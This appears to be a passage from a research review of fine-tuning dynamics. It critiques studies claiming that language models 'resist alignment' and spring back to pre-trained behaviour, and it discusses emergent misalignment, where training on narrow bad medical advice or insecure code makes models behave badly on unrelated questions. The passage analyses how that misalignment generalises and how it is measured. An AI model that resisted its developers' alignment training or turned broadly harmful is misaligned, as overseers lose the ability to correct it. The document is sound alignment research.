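Their own experiments also show that the learning rate matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the new data. Models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had rotated further from the originals. In the first 100 steps, the rotation was roughly proportional to the step size, but the loss improved less than proportionally. Larger steps therefore produce more rotation for the same improvement.

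Springer and colleagues' experiments with small models don't rule out this explanation. The learning rate ended at zero for every model, but the longer schedules also included more steps at low rates. Pre-training for different lengths at a constant rate would separate the effect of training length from the effect of those extra low-rate steps.

Chen and colleagues report that the region around a model widens during pre-training, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the disagreement may come from using different measures. Longer training can increase the correct token's lead over the alternatives, so its probability can fall further before the answer changes. Right-or-wrong scores could then become less sensitive to changes in the weights even as the loss becomes more sensitive. None of these studies compared both measures on the same checkpoints.

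### Do models spring back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are "elastic". It claims that they resist alignment, which is fine-tuning a model to behave as its developers intend, and are pulled quickly back to their pre-trained behaviour when further training disturbs them.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned models for one pass through a dataset and saved three checkpoints. They collected answers from each checkpoint, then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. They used three datasets and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny. The largest gap was between losses of 0.227 and 0.323, and the smallest was between 0.1719 and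 0.1721.

The two losses are measured on different answers, so the comparison is hard to interpret. A model's loss on a set of answers is the entropy of those answers plus a term for how far the model's predictions are from them. If earlier checkpoints generate more predictable answers, any model will have a lower loss on them, whether or not it is drawn back. Subtracting each set's entropy would remove this problem.

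To test their second claim, which they call rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired behaviour, such as positive film reviews. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more training in the first direction started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than the others', though the decline slowed over time.

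The new examples trained the models toward the opposite behaviour, so their return was not spontaneous. A fast initial fall is also normal, because cross-entropy gives larger gradients for examples to which a model assigns low probability. The best-trained models therefore get the largest gradients when the data are reversed.

This doesn't explain why those models ended up below the others. If the models differed only in score, one that started higher would slow down as it reached the others' level and would not fall below them. The first round of fine-tuning must have changed something else, perhaps making the behaviour easier to alter in either direction. A useful control would fine-tune the models towards a third behaviour, equally unlike the current one and the pre-trained one. If they moved there just as fast, they would be generally easy to change rather than elastic.

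Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training (tested at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues take the TinyLlama result as a sign that more pre-training strengthens the pull. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training makes models more sensitive to fine-tuning in general, which would also speed up the fall, even without a pull towards any particular state.

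The theory behind elasticity compares a model to a series of springs, with larger datasets acting as stiffer springs. It treats the model as the best compression of all its training data together, so a small dataset has little influence beside a huge one. Real fine-tuning uses the datasets one after another, and the pre-training text no longer contributes to the gradient. The theorem therefore describes a compromise between datasets and doesn't show that a dataset continues to influence the model once training on it stops. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about how the data are distributed as the theory's main limitation, and say they have not tested elasticity throughout pre-training and alignment.

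### From narrow bad advice to broad bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why training doesn't find the narrower solution, in which a model gives bad advice only on the topic it was trained on.

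A 48-layer chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other topics to the training data did not confine the bad answers to medical questions. The model still gave bad answers to general questions when bad advice made up a sixth of the data. When the bad advice was diluted enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

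They did obtain a narrow solution by adding a KL divergence penalty to the loss. The penalty measures how much the probabilities of the fine-tuned model's answers differ from the original model's on non-medical topics. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no bad answers to the general test questions.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three versions of the experiment. One added a single vector to the model's activity, and the other two trained small or somewhat larger sets of extra weights, called adapters, while leaving the original weights fixed. They used two measures:

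- Efficiency is how low the loss on the medical examples gets for a given size of the added weights. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size.
- Stability is how slowly the loss rises under noise. They replaced the added weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

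The second measure shows only how well a solution tolerates noise, since no training follows the noise. In a third test, Soligo and colleagues started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples. The model moved to the general solution and began to answer other questions badly too. This happened with both the single vector and the adapters.

Among the language-model experiments here, this is the clearest evidence of a pull toward one solution. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the general solution both from the original chat model and from a model that had already learned the task narrowly. The general solution therefore behaves like an attractor, at least from these starting points. The narrow solution is not an attractor of ordinary fine-tuning, since training moved the model away from it. A high loss barrier between the two solutions is also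 unlikely, because training went from one to the other.

The current training loss determines which solution the model moves towards. Removing the penalty changed which solution had the lower loss, and training moved the model towards that solution. When Soligo and colleagues added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, the model eventually became narrow. Further training can therefore move a model out of the general solution, and these experiments don't show that a model would drift towards that solution when trained on unrelated data.

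It is unclear why the general solution has a lower loss on medical questions. In the discussion below the update, one commenter suggested that a narrow model must first recognise a question as medical and sometimes fails. Even rare failures can add a lot to cross-entropy loss. If a narrow model gives the expected token 90% probability on 95% of examples and 1% on the rest, its average loss is 0.33. A general model that always gives the expected token 75% has a loss of 0.29. Another commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A third pointed out that another model had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so adopting that general attitude may be the easiest way to imitate the data.

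### How robust the broad effect is

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but questions its stability, finding the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. These cycles are further evidence against a permanent trap, and the length effect shows that how quickly a model appears to return can depend on superficial features of the data.

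The measurements also have problems. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies use the same small set of questions, and that the results depend on the questions, the judge that rates the answers and the thresholds. A model that has only become less capable can also count as misaligned. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

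The general solution may therefore be several different states with the same score. Soligo and colleagues' vector experiment partly avoids this problem, because they could follow the vector itself as it turned towards the general solution. For the adapters, one could repeat the drift test from several narrow solutions, compare the resulting models on each behaviour separately, and check for loss barriers between them.
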